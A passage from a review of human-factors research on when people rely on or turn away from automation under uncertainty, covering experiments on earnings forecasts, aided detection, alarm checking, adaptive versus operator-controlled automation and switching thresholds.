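Making a task more uncertain is different from telling people how uncertain it already is. Most of the experiments on houses and vehicles compared more uncertain advice with less uncertain advice. Designers usually can't change how predictable a task is, so they only have to decide whether to show the uncertainty.

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied that choice with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. An AI tool recommended which hours to work and estimated their earnings. The drivers used it for up to seven days while earning their actual income, and could follow its schedule or ignore it. One group saw a single earnings estimate for the week, and a second saw an estimate for each day. A third saw a range from a bad week to a good one. A fourth saw the same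 range, worded more cautiously as what an average driver would earn.

Drivers who saw plain ranges began with more trust than those who saw a single weekly figure (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors. They measured reliance by whether a driver planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. On a day of disappointing earnings, the estimated rate of reliance was 32% with the single weekly figure, 50% with plain ranges, 59% with cautiously worded ranges and 60% with daily figures. Only the last two were significantly higher than the first.

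So cautious wording was associated with higher reliance but not with higher trust, another case in which trust and use did not change together. The result also suggests that people don't always rely less on a machine that expresses uncertainty. Drivers already know that earnings vary, so a range may match their experience. Three of the four drivers interviewed about ranges liked them and said they paid attention to the optimistic figure, which is similar to the preference for a forecaster with some chance of an excellent result.

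Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the study, and the measure counts anyone who dropped out as having stopped relying on the tool, although some may have left because they were tired of surveys. The measure also mainly reflects whether drivers planned to use the tool, rather than whether they followed its schedule. Chen and colleagues did not compare drivers in steady markets with drivers in volatile ones, so the study can't show whether unpredictable earnings raise or lower use.

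It does show how much feedback can matter. When drivers felt they had earned at least what the tool predicted, they relied on it about 21 percentage points more often, even at the same level of trust. In a volatile market, earnings fall short of a single estimate on more days, and each shortfall gives the driver a reason to stop using the tool.

### Asking the machine to explain itself

People can want more information from a machine in a hard case without wanting it to take over. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined this using the same kind of vehicle missions as the study of stated confidence. The recommender was always on and was right 80% of the time, but participants could choose its transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning it displayed. At the high setting, they could see which factors the recommender had used, such as rain on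 the route, and how each had changed its scores.

In the first experiment, 73 participants looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose high or low transparency. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions. They rated those missions 5.5 out of ten for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the missions where they chose low transparency. In a second experiment, 88 people could ask for the extra detail at any point during a mission, and they did so on 43% of missions.

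Decision risk, meaning how bad the consequences of a wrong choice would be, had little or no effect. Participants lost more of their bonus for errors on high-risk missions, but they chose high transparency on 40% of these missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The total bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do if a mistake could kill someone.

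The freedom to choose didn't help participants tell good advice from bad, and many hardly used that freedom. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for the extra detail and 12 always did, which resembles operators' tendency to settle on one level of automation. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people avoid high transparency because it gives them more to read, and that they may judge poorly when they need it.

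The difficulty result agrees with the selective access experiment, in which people requested an aid more often when the stimulus was unclear. People kept the final decision in both experiments, so neither can show whether they would hand a difficult mission over to the recommender entirely. Someone who asks to see the recommender's reasoning may intend to check it before overruling the recommendation.

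### The conditions side by side

The table sorts the main evidence. "Effect unknown" means the experiment does not show what difference feedback made, and a dash means there is nothing to enter.

| What is uncertain | Type of automation | Feedback on errors | Stakes | What happens to use as uncertainty rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Discretionary forecasts | Effect unknown | Small payments | Falls | Dietvorst and Bharti |
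| Outcome | Static advice | Daily demand | Imaginary shop | Rises at first, then the difference disappears | Altintas and colleagues |
| Outcome, with ranges on display | Discretionary schedule | Daily earnings | Real income | Not tested; displaying ranges did not lower use | Chen and colleagues |
| Outcome and evidence together | Static advice | Effect unknown | Small bonus | People switch to the AI's answer more | Salimzadeh and colleagues |
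| Evidence | Discretionary advice | Effect unknown | Low | Requests rise | Ben Yaakov and colleagues |
| Evidence | Discretionary control | — | — | No good study | — |
| Machine, from its stated confidence | Static advice | After every mission | Small bonus | Falls | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* |
| Machine, from the range around its answer | Static advice | Effect unknown | Small bonus | Falls | Holstein and colleagues; Asrzad and colleagues |
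| Machine, from its reliability | Discretionary control | Signal when it fails | Simulator | Preferred level falls, but nobody switched | *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* |
| Difficulty rises, with little known about uncertainty | Discretionary aid | After every trial | Low | Rises, clearly in one experiment and weakly in another | Patton's ship experiments |
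| Any kind | Discretionary control | Present or absent, for comparison | High | No good study | — |

Only doubt about the machine lowers use, or the wish for it, in nearly every experiment. This is the least surprising result, because a machine that is more likely to be wrong is usually worth less to its user. The evidence that people avoid machines because *the world* is uncertain comes mainly from forecasting experiments, with some support from the insurance study. Existing results suggest that evidence uncertainty increases use, but only of advice.

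The stakes column shows that only gig drivers risked part of their income, while everyone else risked a few dollars or nothing. The effects of feedback are also poorly understood. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received an AI's recommendations without knowing how reliable it was or learning whether it had been right. The paper says they may have changed their minds by a rule of thumb that favours what they already believe, and it leaves the effects of feedback and higher stakes to future work. In the bread shop, the early effect of uncertainty disappeared as people gained experience with the machine, so an experiment without feedback could be a poor guide to what people do after a month in the job.

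### An experiment that would decide the matter

The literature lacks an experiment that varies all three kinds of uncertainty in one task while keeping the automation equally useful. Suppose participants watch a boat on a radar screen and mark where they expect it to be in ten seconds. Random gusts that push the boat after they mark the spot would add outcome uncertainty. Blurring the boat's current position would add evidence uncertainty. Before each set of 20 boats, participants would choose whether to mark the positions themselves or leave the whole set to the automation.

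To keep the machine's advantage constant, the researchers would first measure how far each person misses in every condition, then adjust the automation to miss by four metres less on average. In calm, clear conditions, a person might miss by 10 metres and the machine by 6. With gusts, the figures might be 20 and 16. If pay falls by one cent for each metre of error, handing over to the machine earns the person an average of four cents more per boat in both conditions, so someone who cared only about money would make the same choice in each.

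Machine uncertainty is harder to vary, because a less reliable machine is normally less useful. The researchers could instead vary how much participants know about the machine. Some would see its results for 200 earlier boats and others would see results for only five, with the same average error. The machine would be equally good in both cases, but the second group would have more reason to be unsure how accurate it is.

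Combining the three changes gives eight conditions, ranging from calm, clear and well documented to gusty, blurred and barely known. In each condition, half the participants should learn their own average error and the machine's before they choose. If these participants still used the automation less when gusts began, the reason could not be that they didn't know which was more accurate. The researchers should also ask participants how likely they think they and the machine each are to land almost exactly on the boat, since diminishing sensitivity to error affects the choice through that belief. Some participants should rate their trust and self-confidence before choosing and others afterwards, in case the questions affect the choice.

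An experiment like this is practical. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) already crossed stakes, outside uncertainty and how easily people could check the advice, in eight scenarios with 285 participants. Those participants rated advice and said how much they intended to rely on it, but they did not hand anything over. The boat experiment would have to be larger. If each person made one choice, detecting a change in use from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people on each side of the comparison, or 780 in all. Testing whether feedback changes that effect by ten percentage points would take about four times as many.

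The three views predict different results. If people dislike consistent machines in an unpredictable world, gusts should lower use even among those who know the machine is better, and especially among those who think they might hit the boat exactly. If unsure people look for help, blur should raise use, and so should gusts if they lower people's confidence. If only trust and self-confidence matter, gusts and blur should make no difference among people who give the same ratings of both, and a short record should lower use only as far as it lowers trust. If use falls with gusts and rises with blur, the first two views would each be right about a different kind of uncertainty.

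## When using automation less is a mistake, and what it costs

People who use a machine less when a task becomes uncertain make a mistake only if the machine would have given a better result. An average over all cases can't settle this, because a machine that is better on average may still be worse on the case at hand. A person should use the machine on a given case if

machine's expected result − cost of engaging and checking it > person's expected result

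The expected result depends on how likely each error is and how bad it would be. Using automation can take time, effort and attention that other work needs. It can also free them up, as when an aviator hands over the tracking task and does the other three tasks better.

### The same habit with two machines

Suppose half of a person's cases are clear and half are uncertain. On clear cases, the person is right 90% of the time and the machine 85%. On uncertain cases, the person is right 55% of the time and the machine 70%. A second machine is also right 85% of the time on clear cases, but only 45% of the time on uncertain ones. The table shows the share of all cases decided correctly, ignoring the cost of using the machine.

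| When the person uses the machine | With the better machine | With the worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Always | 77.5% | 65% |
| Only on clear cases | 70% | 70% |
| Only on uncertain cases | 80% | 67.5% |

Someone who uses the better machine only on clear cases gets 70% right, which is less than they would get with no machine, because they hand over the cases they do better than the machine and keep the ones they do worse. Someone who uses it the same amount, but only on uncertain cases, gets 80% right.

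Compared with constant use, withdrawing the better machine on uncertain cases loses 7.5 percentage points. Withdrawing the worse machine there gains five, so the same behaviour is now right. (Never using the worse machine is better still, because the person also beats it on clear cases.)

The time and effort involved could change these answers. The better machine gets 15 more uncertain cases in 100 right than the person, so it is worth using there unless the effort of engaging and checking it outweighs those 15 extra correct answers. On clear cases, a busy person might reasonably accept five more errors in 100 if the attention this frees prevents more than five equally serious errors elsewhere.

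### When checking is worth the trouble

A person who can check a machine's answer has a third option besides following it and ignoring it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for alarms, which Jessie Yang proposed. It assumes that checking costs something and always reveals the truth. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are right and *k* the cost of a check. Let *F* be what a person gains by not responding to a false alarm instead of responding to it, and *T* what they gain by responding to a true one instead of ignoring it. The person should

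- follow the alarm without checking if *p* is above 1 − *k*/*F*
- ignore it if *p* is below *k*/*T*
- check it if *p* is in between.

Suppose a correct response earns ten points, a wrong one loses ten, and each check deducts five. *F* and *T* are then both 20, so the person should check when between 25% and 75% of alarms are right. If 60% are right, checking earns five points on average, following the alarm earns two, and ignoring it loses two. If 80% are right, following earns six and checking earns five. If a check deducts only one point, checking is best when between 5% and 95% of alarms are right.

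When the evidence is uncertain, checking it is less likely to reveal the truth. A pilot who looks out into haze to verify a warning may learn little, and then has to decide whether to follow it anyway.

Schuler also combined results from earlier experiments in which people did two tasks at once. The more accurate an aid was, the more often people followed it without checking and the less often they checked it. The two trends crossed when roughly 70% of alarms, or 60% of the aid's silences, were right. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid stops being worth having when it is right less than about 70% of the time. That figure is an average across many tasks, so it would be misleading as a general rule. In the constructed example, a machine that is right 70% of the time is well worth using on uncertain cases, but one that is right 85% of the time is not worth using on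 clear ones.

Skipping checks can improve the overall result even if it does nothing for the task the aid supports. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while watching for human figures in photographs. An aid announced whether there was a figure. It was right 70% of the time when it gave an alert and 84% when it did not. To check, participants had to leave the tracking screen. They followed 29% of alerts without checking in the first quarter of the 100 trials and 54% in the last. Their detection score hardly changed (102 to 99), while their tracking score rose from 156 to 202. Practice at tracking probably explains part of that rise, since everyone did the trials in the same order. Still, the detection score alone would not have shown the main reason for relying on the aid.

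### What more use was worth to the Army's aviators

In the Army simulator study, 17 aviators each did four sessions of about five minutes, handling several tasks at once with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues found that a 10% increase in automation use was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. If the relationship is linear, going from no use to constant use would add about 10.6 points.

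The estimated effect of automation use on the aviators' workload ratings was close to zero (p = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. The aviators may also have used the attention they saved on their other jobs, which would raise the score without making the session feel easier. Or heavy workload may have led them to use automation more, since they accepted more prompts when their workload was high. This could hide any relief the automation gave.

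The study also compared automation that aviators started unprompted with automation they started after a prompt. Both were associated with more time using automation, but the association was stronger for unprompted starts (a coefficient of 0.309, against 0.193). If the model measured use as a share of time, as the study's charts do, these coefficients correspond to differences of about 31 and 19 percentage points. Ranes and colleagues conclude that people keep automation on for longer when they decide to start it themselves.

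That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The study reports no direct test of the difference between the two coefficients, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ .08). Prompts also appeared only after performance had dropped, so an aviator who responded to one often had less of the session left to use the automation than someone who had switched it on at the start.

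The study had only 17 participants, but the link between automation use and performance in this simulator was strong enough to detect. The sample is too small to show precisely how large the benefit is or to rule out a moderate effect on workload. Cause and effect are also unclear, because nobody assigned the aviators to use more or less automation. Aviators who manage their attention well might both score higher and delegate more, which would exaggerate the benefit. But prompts tended to start the automation when things were going badly, which would make the benefit look smaller. The study also didn't compare person and machine at the same moments, so it can't identify which decisions to keep manual control were mistakes.

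Patton's first ship experiment comes closer to that comparison. Participants were right about 43% of the time with the aid and 26% without it, yet they left it off in more than two out of five trials. Requiring people to use such an aid first may help somewhat. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) made participants gather plenty of evidence about ships' movements and use a machine-learning aid heavily. When participants could then choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but still performed better than they had unaided.

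### Why person and machine together can do worse than the machine

The loss in performance from under-using automation is easiest to measure when the person and the machine judge the same cases. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had 113 people in three experiments sort images of a fictional mineral. Each image contained blue and orange dots, split about 52% to 48%, and participants had to decide which colour was more common. On half the test trials, an aid that supposedly analysed the sample's chemistry gave its answer first. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

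Participants made about 16 errors per 100 images without the aid and about 10 with it. They would have made 7 if they had always given the aid's answer.

The best strategy would have done better than either. The person looked at colours and the aid at chemistry, so each had evidence that the other lacked. Bartlett and McCarley calculate the best possible joint performance from each one's sensitivity:

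d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ machine²)

The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3. If a person with a d′ of 2.2 combined their judgment well with the aid's, their joint d′ would be about 3.7, or about three errors per 100 images. Participants were less accurate than if they had always followed the aid, and they fell short of the combined accuracy by about twice as much.

In two of the experiments, participants who saw how strong the aid's evidence was did no better than those who saw only its verdict. A points system for right and wrong answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the explanation that people lean towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. In their model, participants should have required much stronger evidence before contradicting the aid, but they raised their standard only about half as much as they should have.

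This shortfall is common. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding of poor aid use in security screening. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants used a simulated facial recognition system to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Their average accuracy was again below the system's, although 46.3% of them matched or beat the system. Many individuals can therefore use a system well even when the group's average accuracy is lower than the system's.

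*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. Some had a harder task than others, and some had a more reliable aid. With the aid, people always performed below the best possible level, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. They fell furthest short when the task was most difficult and when the aid was most reliable.

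This is the best evidence that under-use is worst on hard tasks, and it is consistent with the experiments in which people used advice more as tasks became harder. People can use advice more on harder tasks and still fall further short of how much they should use it. Suppose people who disagree with an aid should give way 20% of the time on an easy task and 80% on a hard one. If they actually give way 15% and 45% of the time, their use triples, but their under-use grows from five percentage points to 35. The experiment varied difficulty with an aid that gave advice, so it does not show what happens when outcomes become unpredictable or when people hand over control.

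The quality of the aid can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and found that the 85% and 96% aids improved people's discrimination. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared aids with the same three levels of reliability, points out that people came closer to the best possible performance as the aid got worse. The best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who ignore aids too much seem to use a bad aid well, even though they have not become better at using it.

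### Why people turn down a better aid

Dzindolet and colleagues give several reasons why someone would rely on their own judgment when a machine's is better. The main one resembles the rule that use depends on trust minus self-confidence, combined with people's tendency to overestimate themselves. A more reliable aid won't increase use unless people come to think it is better than they are.

An earlier experiment by the same group shows how strongly people can prefer their own judgment. Students looked at 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three-quarters of a second, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. They saw an automated detector's decision only after making their own. At the end, they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count in ten randomly selected trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Among those who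 had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own decisions.

Low expectations of machines can't explain this. On average, students predicted that an automated helper would make 14 errors in 200 trials and a human helper 46. The students' written reasons suggest other causes. Nearly a quarter of those in one experiment wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some felt obliged to rely on themselves because it seemed fairer to earn the reward by their own work. About 17% of those with an automated aid gave this kind of reason, compared with 44% of those with a human one. Among students who learned that they and the aid had done about equally well, 71% explained that choosing the aid would not earn them more. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that such people chose themselves because it gave them a feeling of control.

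People don't always explain their own choices accurately, but these reasons make it harder to say when using automation less is a mistake. A student who would rather earn a smaller reward unaided gives up some coupons for something they wanted more. If a baggage screener makes the same choice, passengers bear the consequences. Whether the choice is a mistake therefore depends partly on whose goals count, and in most safety-critical work the operator's satisfaction should count for little.

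Dzindolet and colleagues report that students under-used the detector less when shown how much better it had performed, but the 81% who kept their own decisions had also received such feedback. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) expected feedback to increase reliance on a good alarm system by raising trust in it or lowering overconfidence.

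The framework also gives a reason why people might use automation less when a task is difficult. People work less hard in a group when they think the others can manage without them. In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone. When the object was a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for, people in groups worked as hard as those working alone. An operator facing a difficult case may similarly feel that their own contribution is essential and take over from the machine. However, this is an analogy from human groups, and the framework does not include a test of it with automation.

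The framework's predictions about stakes are unclear. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that larger rewards and penalties make people try harder themselves and so rely less on aids, which might explain why some Gulf War soldiers reported turning their automated systems off. Yet they also predict that higher stakes would have reduced under-use in their own experiments. Both could be true in different circumstances, but the framework does not explain when each applies.

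### When holding back is right

Machines often fail in conditions their builders didn't plan for, and people may be right to take over then. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people drove a robot through a flat from another room. They could steer it themselves, with the robot slowing near obstacles, or choose a destination and let it find its own way. The robot's laser scanner detected obstacles at only one height, so it sometimes hit objects that stuck out above or below that height.

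Twelve people who could let the robot drive itself took back control, nine in the more complex task and three in the simpler one. Some did so because the robot was stuck between obstacles or wasn't going where they wanted. Others were unsure what it was doing or feared a collision. Six of the twelve returned to automatic driving after dealing with the problem. These people used automation less on the harder task, but their reasons concerned what the robot could do.

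It is less clear whether this improved the result. Participants rated their own performance higher with automatic driving on the simple task (4.32 against 3.74 out of five) and with manual steering on the complex one (4.50 against 4.16). But in the complex task, about as many people completed everything with manual steering (10) as with automatic driving (11). The complex task was also longer, so it gave people more chances to switch.

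People may also know something that the machine does not. In the constructed example, the person gets 55% of uncertain cases right on average. Suppose they have extra information, such as a phone call from a colleague, in one uncertain case out of five, and get 95% of those cases right but only 45% of the rest. If the machine gets 70% of both kinds right, the person should keep the cases with extra information and hand over the others. Then 75% of uncertain cases would be right. If the person also did the clear cases by hand, 82.5% of all cases would be right, compared with 80% if they handed over every uncertain case.

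This works only if people can tell which cases to handle themselves. That is risky to assume, because the trip planners became worse at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when the trip was uncertain. Skill matters too. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved novices' detection but made no detectable difference to that of certified screeners, who were already much better. The difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), but it is what the standard would predict, since a novice would lose more than an expert by ignoring the aid.

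People can also be right to use a more accurate machine less if its errors are more severe. Suppose each of a person's errors does one unit of harm, while nine out of ten of the machine's errors do one unit and the tenth does ten. The person is wrong on 45% of uncertain cases, for an average harm of 0.45 units per case. The machine is wrong on only 30%, but its average harm is 0.3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.57 units, so the person should do these cases by hand despite making more errors.

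Using automation too much has caused serious accidents. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, Colombia, entered part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and selected the first beacon it listed. That beacon was behind them, near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn towards it and hit a mountain.

Experiments have found over-use too. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a study in which operators relied too much on automated monitoring when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people sought an aid's help more often on difficult tasks and that it influenced them more on those tasks, which can harm performance if the aid is unreliable. In the facial recognition study, people who trusted the system gained more from it overall, but they also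 seemed more likely to accept its errors.

People who make more errors when an aid is wrong than when it is right are not necessarily over-using it. Dzindolet and colleagues measured over-use in another photograph experiment, in which students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the researchers took this as a sign that over-use was more common than under-use. But even someone who used the detector perfectly would make more errors when it was wrong, because relying on a good aid means sometimes accepting its mistakes. To establish over-use, researchers have to show that people would have done better overall by following the aid less.

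Using a machine can also prevent people from learning. Participants in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* did better with an automated aid than people without one, but worse than the aid alone. When the researchers suddenly withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned the task. A trainee may therefore be right to do some cases by hand even though the machine is better at them, if the practice prevents more errors later than it causes now.

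## Who should set the level of automation

Designers disagree about whether automation should be adaptable, with the person changing its level, or adaptive, with the system changing it, because both options have drawbacks. If people switch off helpful automation when a task becomes uncertain, they will continue to under-use it under a design that lets them set the level. A system that sets the level itself could prevent this, but only if it assesses the situation better than its users do. Users may also lose track of which tasks are theirs, or reject a system that overrules them.

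Some earlier findings favour adaptable automation. The people who took over from a robot stuck between obstacles could see trouble that its scanner missed. More people chose a statistical model when they could adjust its forecasts. The Army's aviators seemed to keep automation on longer when they had started it unprompted. An adaptable system is also easier to build, because it doesn't have to detect how well its user is coping.

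Adaptable automation changes only if people change it, and many settle on one setting. They do this both when choosing a level of automation and when choosing how much of a recommender's reasoning to see. If someone never reconsiders the level, the automation is static in practice, and the designer's choice of starting level may matter more than the freedom to change it.

### What it costs to decide

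Choosing a level of automation also takes effort. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured this effort in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, as part of research for NASA. Students tracked a target with a joystick, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated monitoring system. There were two experiments, each with 36 people in the analysis. In one of them, half the students could press the space bar to automate the tracking for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the other students was paired with someone in that group and received automation at the same moments, with no control over it.

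Both groups therefore had the same amount of automation, but the students who controlled it did worse, even though their partners received help timed for someone else's difficulties. The students in control had an average error in managing fuel of 182.8, compared with 127.7 for their partners, and rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5. Bailey and colleagues argue that watching their own performance and deciding when to press the button was an extra task for these students.

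Students who used the button more often tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that invoking the automation distracted them. However, the students were told to press the button when their performance slipped, so poor trackers would have pressed it more often even if it didn't distract them.

Most students automated the tracking only about 7% of the time, though some reached 40%. The ten-second limit may be partly responsible, since anyone who wanted two minutes of help had to press the button 12 times instead of deciding once to turn on a switch that stayed on. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of adaptable automation takes a lot of effort to use, and other kinds may take much less.

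In the other experiment, an adaptive system switched the tracking between manual and automatic according to the student's brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp recorded three rhythms, called alpha, beta and theta, and the system calculated

engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

every two seconds, changing the mode so as to keep engagement steady. These students performed no better than partners who received the same changes at times unrelated to their own brain activity. Their workload averaged 58.6, well below the 73.5 of the students with the button, but the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. This favours adaptive automation for saving effort, though not for improving results. It is also a comparison between two separate experiments, whose participants had different schedules of automation.

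### How an adaptive system changes the level

Suppose an aviator is tracking a target by hand while managing fuel and answering the radio. An adaptive system that helps when the aviator is overloaded would go through these steps:

1. It takes measurements, such as the tracking error, the aviator's heart rate and the number of radio calls.
2. It combines them into an estimate, such as a workload of 80 out of 100.
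3. It compares the estimate with a threshold, say 75.
4. It selects a task to automate and a level of automation for it.
5. It announces the change, or asks for approval, and takes over the task.
6. It keeps measuring, and returns the task when the estimate falls far enough.

Each kind of measurement has a different weakness. Performance is what the system is meant to protect, but it drops only after trouble has begun, and people can keep it up for a while by straining. Events, such as the start of an attack, are easy to detect, but they don't show whether the operator needs help. Measurements of the body can reveal strain before performance drops, but they are ambiguous. The conceptual paper *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) points out that the same reading may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor. A machine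 can also measure its own uncertainty, which shows how far to trust the machine but not how the operator is doing.

Even a fairly accurate detector can cause many unnecessary changes. Suppose an aviator is overloaded 5% of the time, and the system detects 90% of those moments but also reports overload in 10% of normal ones. In 1,000 readings, it would correctly report overload 45 times and wrongly report it 95 times, so about two-thirds of its interventions would be unnecessary. Vogl also argues that a detected change in the operator doesn't prove that performance will suffer or that stepping in would help, so the right response is sometimes to do nothing.

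The Army laboratory has avoided the measurement problem in its simulator for now. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes software that has a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks. The software looks up the score for whatever the aviator is doing, and uses the scenario's script to predict workload five seconds ahead. When workload crosses the upper threshold, it selects the task whose automation should relieve the aviator most. This lets researchers study handovers before they can reliably measure an operator's state, but a real flight has no script from which to predict workload.

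### How to stop repeated switching

Repeated switching around a single threshold can distract the operator. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, warn that this "yo-yo effect" can also increase workload, because the person has to keep working out which tasks are theirs. Their system uses two thresholds. It predicts the person's performance a minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1, automates neglected tasks when the prediction drops below 0.70, and returns tasks only when it rises above 0.85.

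The table compares the two methods on an invented series of predictions.

| Predicted performance | One threshold at 0.70 | On below 0.70, off above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Off | Off |
| 0.69 | On | On |
| 0.71 | Off | On |
| 0.68 | On | On |
| 0.73 | Off | On |
| 0.80 | Off | On |
| 0.86 | Off | Off |

The single threshold causes four changes and the pair causes two. Between 0.70 and 0.85, the system leaves the automation unchanged, much as people do in Gao and Lee's model of when operators switch.

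Even with a gap between the thresholds, the system can keep switching automation on and off, because automation changes the performance that the system measures. Suppose a person would score 0.69 alone and 0.90 with automation. If the system turns automation on at 0.69 and off at 0.90, the score falls back to 0.69 each time automation goes off, and the system turns it on again. Raising the upper threshold to 0.95 would end this cycle, but automation would stay on even after the person no longer needed it. To avoid both problems, the system has to estimate how the person would do without automation, perhaps from the demands of the tasks.

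Waiting for more evidence also reduces switching. Heard and colleagues' system estimates workload every five seconds and can change the automation after three estimates in a row indicate overload or underload. But a system that waits too long leaves people without help when they need it, and may then help them after the difficulty has passed.

### Whether adaptive automation improves performance

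One of the most encouraging results comes from Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen people supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets, guided the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio calls and reported when an icon moved on a map. In the adaptive condition, the software checked halfway through a mission whether the person had noticed at least half of the icon movements. If not, an aid took over identifying targets for the rest of the mission. In the static condition, the aid came on halfway through for everyone.

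| Average result once the aid could be on | No aid | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that adapting it to the person brought a further benefit, since people noticed significantly more movements and reported less workload in the adaptive condition than in the static one. (The difference in answers to the questions could be due to chance.)

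However, the two conditions were almost identical in practice. When the radio task was hard, everyone fell below the threshold, so the aid came on for everyone in both conditions. When it was easy, the adaptive system withheld the aid three times in the first round of missions and once in the second, a total of four missions out of 64. Even if the people in those four missions had gone from noticing no movements to noticing all of them, the average would have risen by only about six percentage points, but the actual difference was 15. Something other than well-timed help must explain most of the difference, and the experiment does not show what.

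Adaptive automation did less well in an experiment with a simulated ground vehicle, reported in Taylor's (2012) dissertation, *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*. Sixty students drove the vehicle along a route while looking for armed people in its video feed and for changes on a map. Some had an aid that drove the vehicle, and others had one that beeped when the map changed. Each aid was always on in two sessions and switched on and off in two others, supposedly according to how demanding the map task was.

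Students with the driving aid correctly identified 43.3% of map changes when it was always on and 40.8% when it was adaptive. Their heart activity also indicated more workload with the adaptive version. Students with the beep identified 59.7% when it was always on and 50.3% when it was adaptive, but the adaptive version seemed to reduce their workload. Taylor calls the adaptive driving aid "clearly detrimental", which is too strong because students with either aid spotted slightly more of the armed people when it was adaptive (75.3% against 71.3% overall).

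The schedule also makes this a poor test of adaptation. The aid changed three minutes after demand did, to imitate a system that needs time to detect a change in the operator. Demand usually changed every six minutes, so the aid was on for exactly half of the demanding time and half of the easy time, and wasn't matched to demand. Students also had the adaptive aid for only half as long as the constant one. The experiment shows the drawbacks of delayed help, but it provides little evidence about how well adaptive aid works when it arrives on time.

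It also shows that a system has to automate the right task. The strain came from watching the map, but the system took over the driving, which the students could already manage. The beep, which helped them notice map changes, improved their performance on the map task much more than automating the driving did.

Heard and colleagues tested their system on 18 people who walked between four screens, each with a different aviation task. When the tasks were most demanding, average performance was 0.56 without adaptation and 0.77 when the system could automate tasks. This was a pilot study, and probably only about four people used the version that adapted only the automation. The score also covered only the tasks a person was actively doing, so automating one task could change the score even if the person did the others equally well.

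A fairer comparison is with a version that kept the same division of work but changed how people and the machine communicated. For example, people could answer a radio request by voice instead of walking over to change the settings by hand. Average performance under high demand was 0.72 with this version, so an overloaded person may benefit from an easier way of doing the task as well as from having less to do.

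O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the research and found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The evidence on recovering from automation failures was more limited but also favourable. They count changes made by the operator as adaptive too, so their conclusion supports changing the level of automation during a task but does not settle who should change it.

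### Giving the person control when the machine is uncertain

The systems described so far add automation when the person needs help. A system can also reduce automation when the machine is likely to fail. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, built one for a robot arm that pushes a peg into a hole, a task resembling drilling in aircraft manufacturing. The machine follows a planned path to where the hole should be. The person steers with a hand controller and can see the real hole through a camera. Software blends the two:

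commanded position = α × machine's position + (1 − α) × person's position

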